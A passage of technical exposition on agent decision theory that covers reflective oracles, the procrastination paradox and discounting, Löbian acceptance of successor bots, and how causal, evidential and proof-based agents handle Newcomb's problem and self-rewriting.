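Discounting removes this circularity. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a press by 0.99. The world model can now represent waiting with a program that, before checking each later agent, halts and outputs 0 with probability 0.01. This program halts with probability 1, so the oracle's answers about it must be correct. Waiting is worth at most 0.99, and pressing is worth 1. The coin's bias toward pressing is therefore at least (1 − 0.99 + 1)/2 = 0.505, so every agent presses as soon as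 it can.

The self-supporting reports also fail. If everyone waits, each report's probability of being 1 must be 0.99 times that of the next report. If the first report had a false value of 0.5, the values for later reports would have to grow, exceeding 1 by the 69th agent after the first. The only consistent value is 0, which is also the correct one. An agent that discounts like this can still delegate. In the valve example, with one step of delay, handing over is worth 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693, which is more than 0.6.

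*reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* mentions Benya Fallenstein's more general proposal to consider only utility functions on which sufficiently late acts have little effect. In the discussion, one participant suggests that the problem matters because people see at once that they have to press the button now, so a theory that misses this has not captured how people reason about infinite cases. But the same participant finds the problem hard to take seriously because infinite decisions seem so unlikely. The restriction also excludes some goals that people might hold. Another participant, who leans toward the restriction, asks whether a wonderful civilization that eventually dies could, for any length of time it lasted, be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

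The good\* bots also fail the button test, though *Working through a small tiling result* does not consider it. In a version of the definition adapted to the button, a bot is good\* if it presses the button or hands over to a bot that is provably good\*. A bot that never presses and always hands over to a copy of itself is then good\* if and only if it is provably good\*. The claim that this bot is good\* is therefore a Henkin sentence, which is provable by Löb's theorem. As a result, a bot using the good\* standard would accept a successor that never presses the button. The chocolate puzzle avoids this problem because every bot in the chain has to take the chocolate itself.

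### Newcomb's problem

Discounting and a well-chosen oracle would remove the failures described so far, but causal agents also have a failure that does not depend on the oracle. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, or nothing if it expects the agent to take both.

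Suppose the predictor uses the oracle to predict a causal agent that asks one question, with taking one box as act 1. The agent's world model runs the predictor the same way for either act, so taking one box is always $1,000 worse. If $1,001,000 has utility 1, the coin has a bias of about 0.4995, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes both boxes. The predictor has predicted this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. The agent could have used the oracle beforehand to learn that the box would be empty, but it would still have taken both.

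Suppose instead that the agent can rewrite itself before the predictor looks at it. Becoming a program that takes one box then causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. Rewriting is worth $1,000,000 and staying the same is worth $1,000, so the coin that compares them has a bias of about 0.999, and the agent rewrites itself. Demski and colleagues cite Newcomb's problem as the case where causal decision theory fails to tile.

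The problem meets the condition of Policy Fairness because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, and an agent that reaches the same choice by different reasoning gets the same money. This counts against one possible defense of causal decision theory, that the problem is unfair because it rewards irrationality. A better defense is that the theory is right to recommend that an agent rewrite itself while it can still influence the prediction and take both boxes once it can't. That may be so, but an agent that followed the first recommendation would no longer be following the theory when the boxes arrived.

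An evidential agent takes one box because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full, and it has no reason to rewrite itself here. It would still want to rewrite itself before the coin flip in counterfactual mugging. A proof-based agent whose goal is to get at least $1,000,000 also takes one box if it can read the code of a predictor that simulates it perfectly. It can use that code to prove "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000", and its rule doesn't require it to prove anything about causes.

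Unlike an ordinary one-boxer, the causal agent's successor would take one box only from predictors who examine the program after the rewrite. If a predictor examined the original program and filled its boxes before the rewrite, nothing the agent does now can change their contents, so by the agent's present standards its successor should take both.
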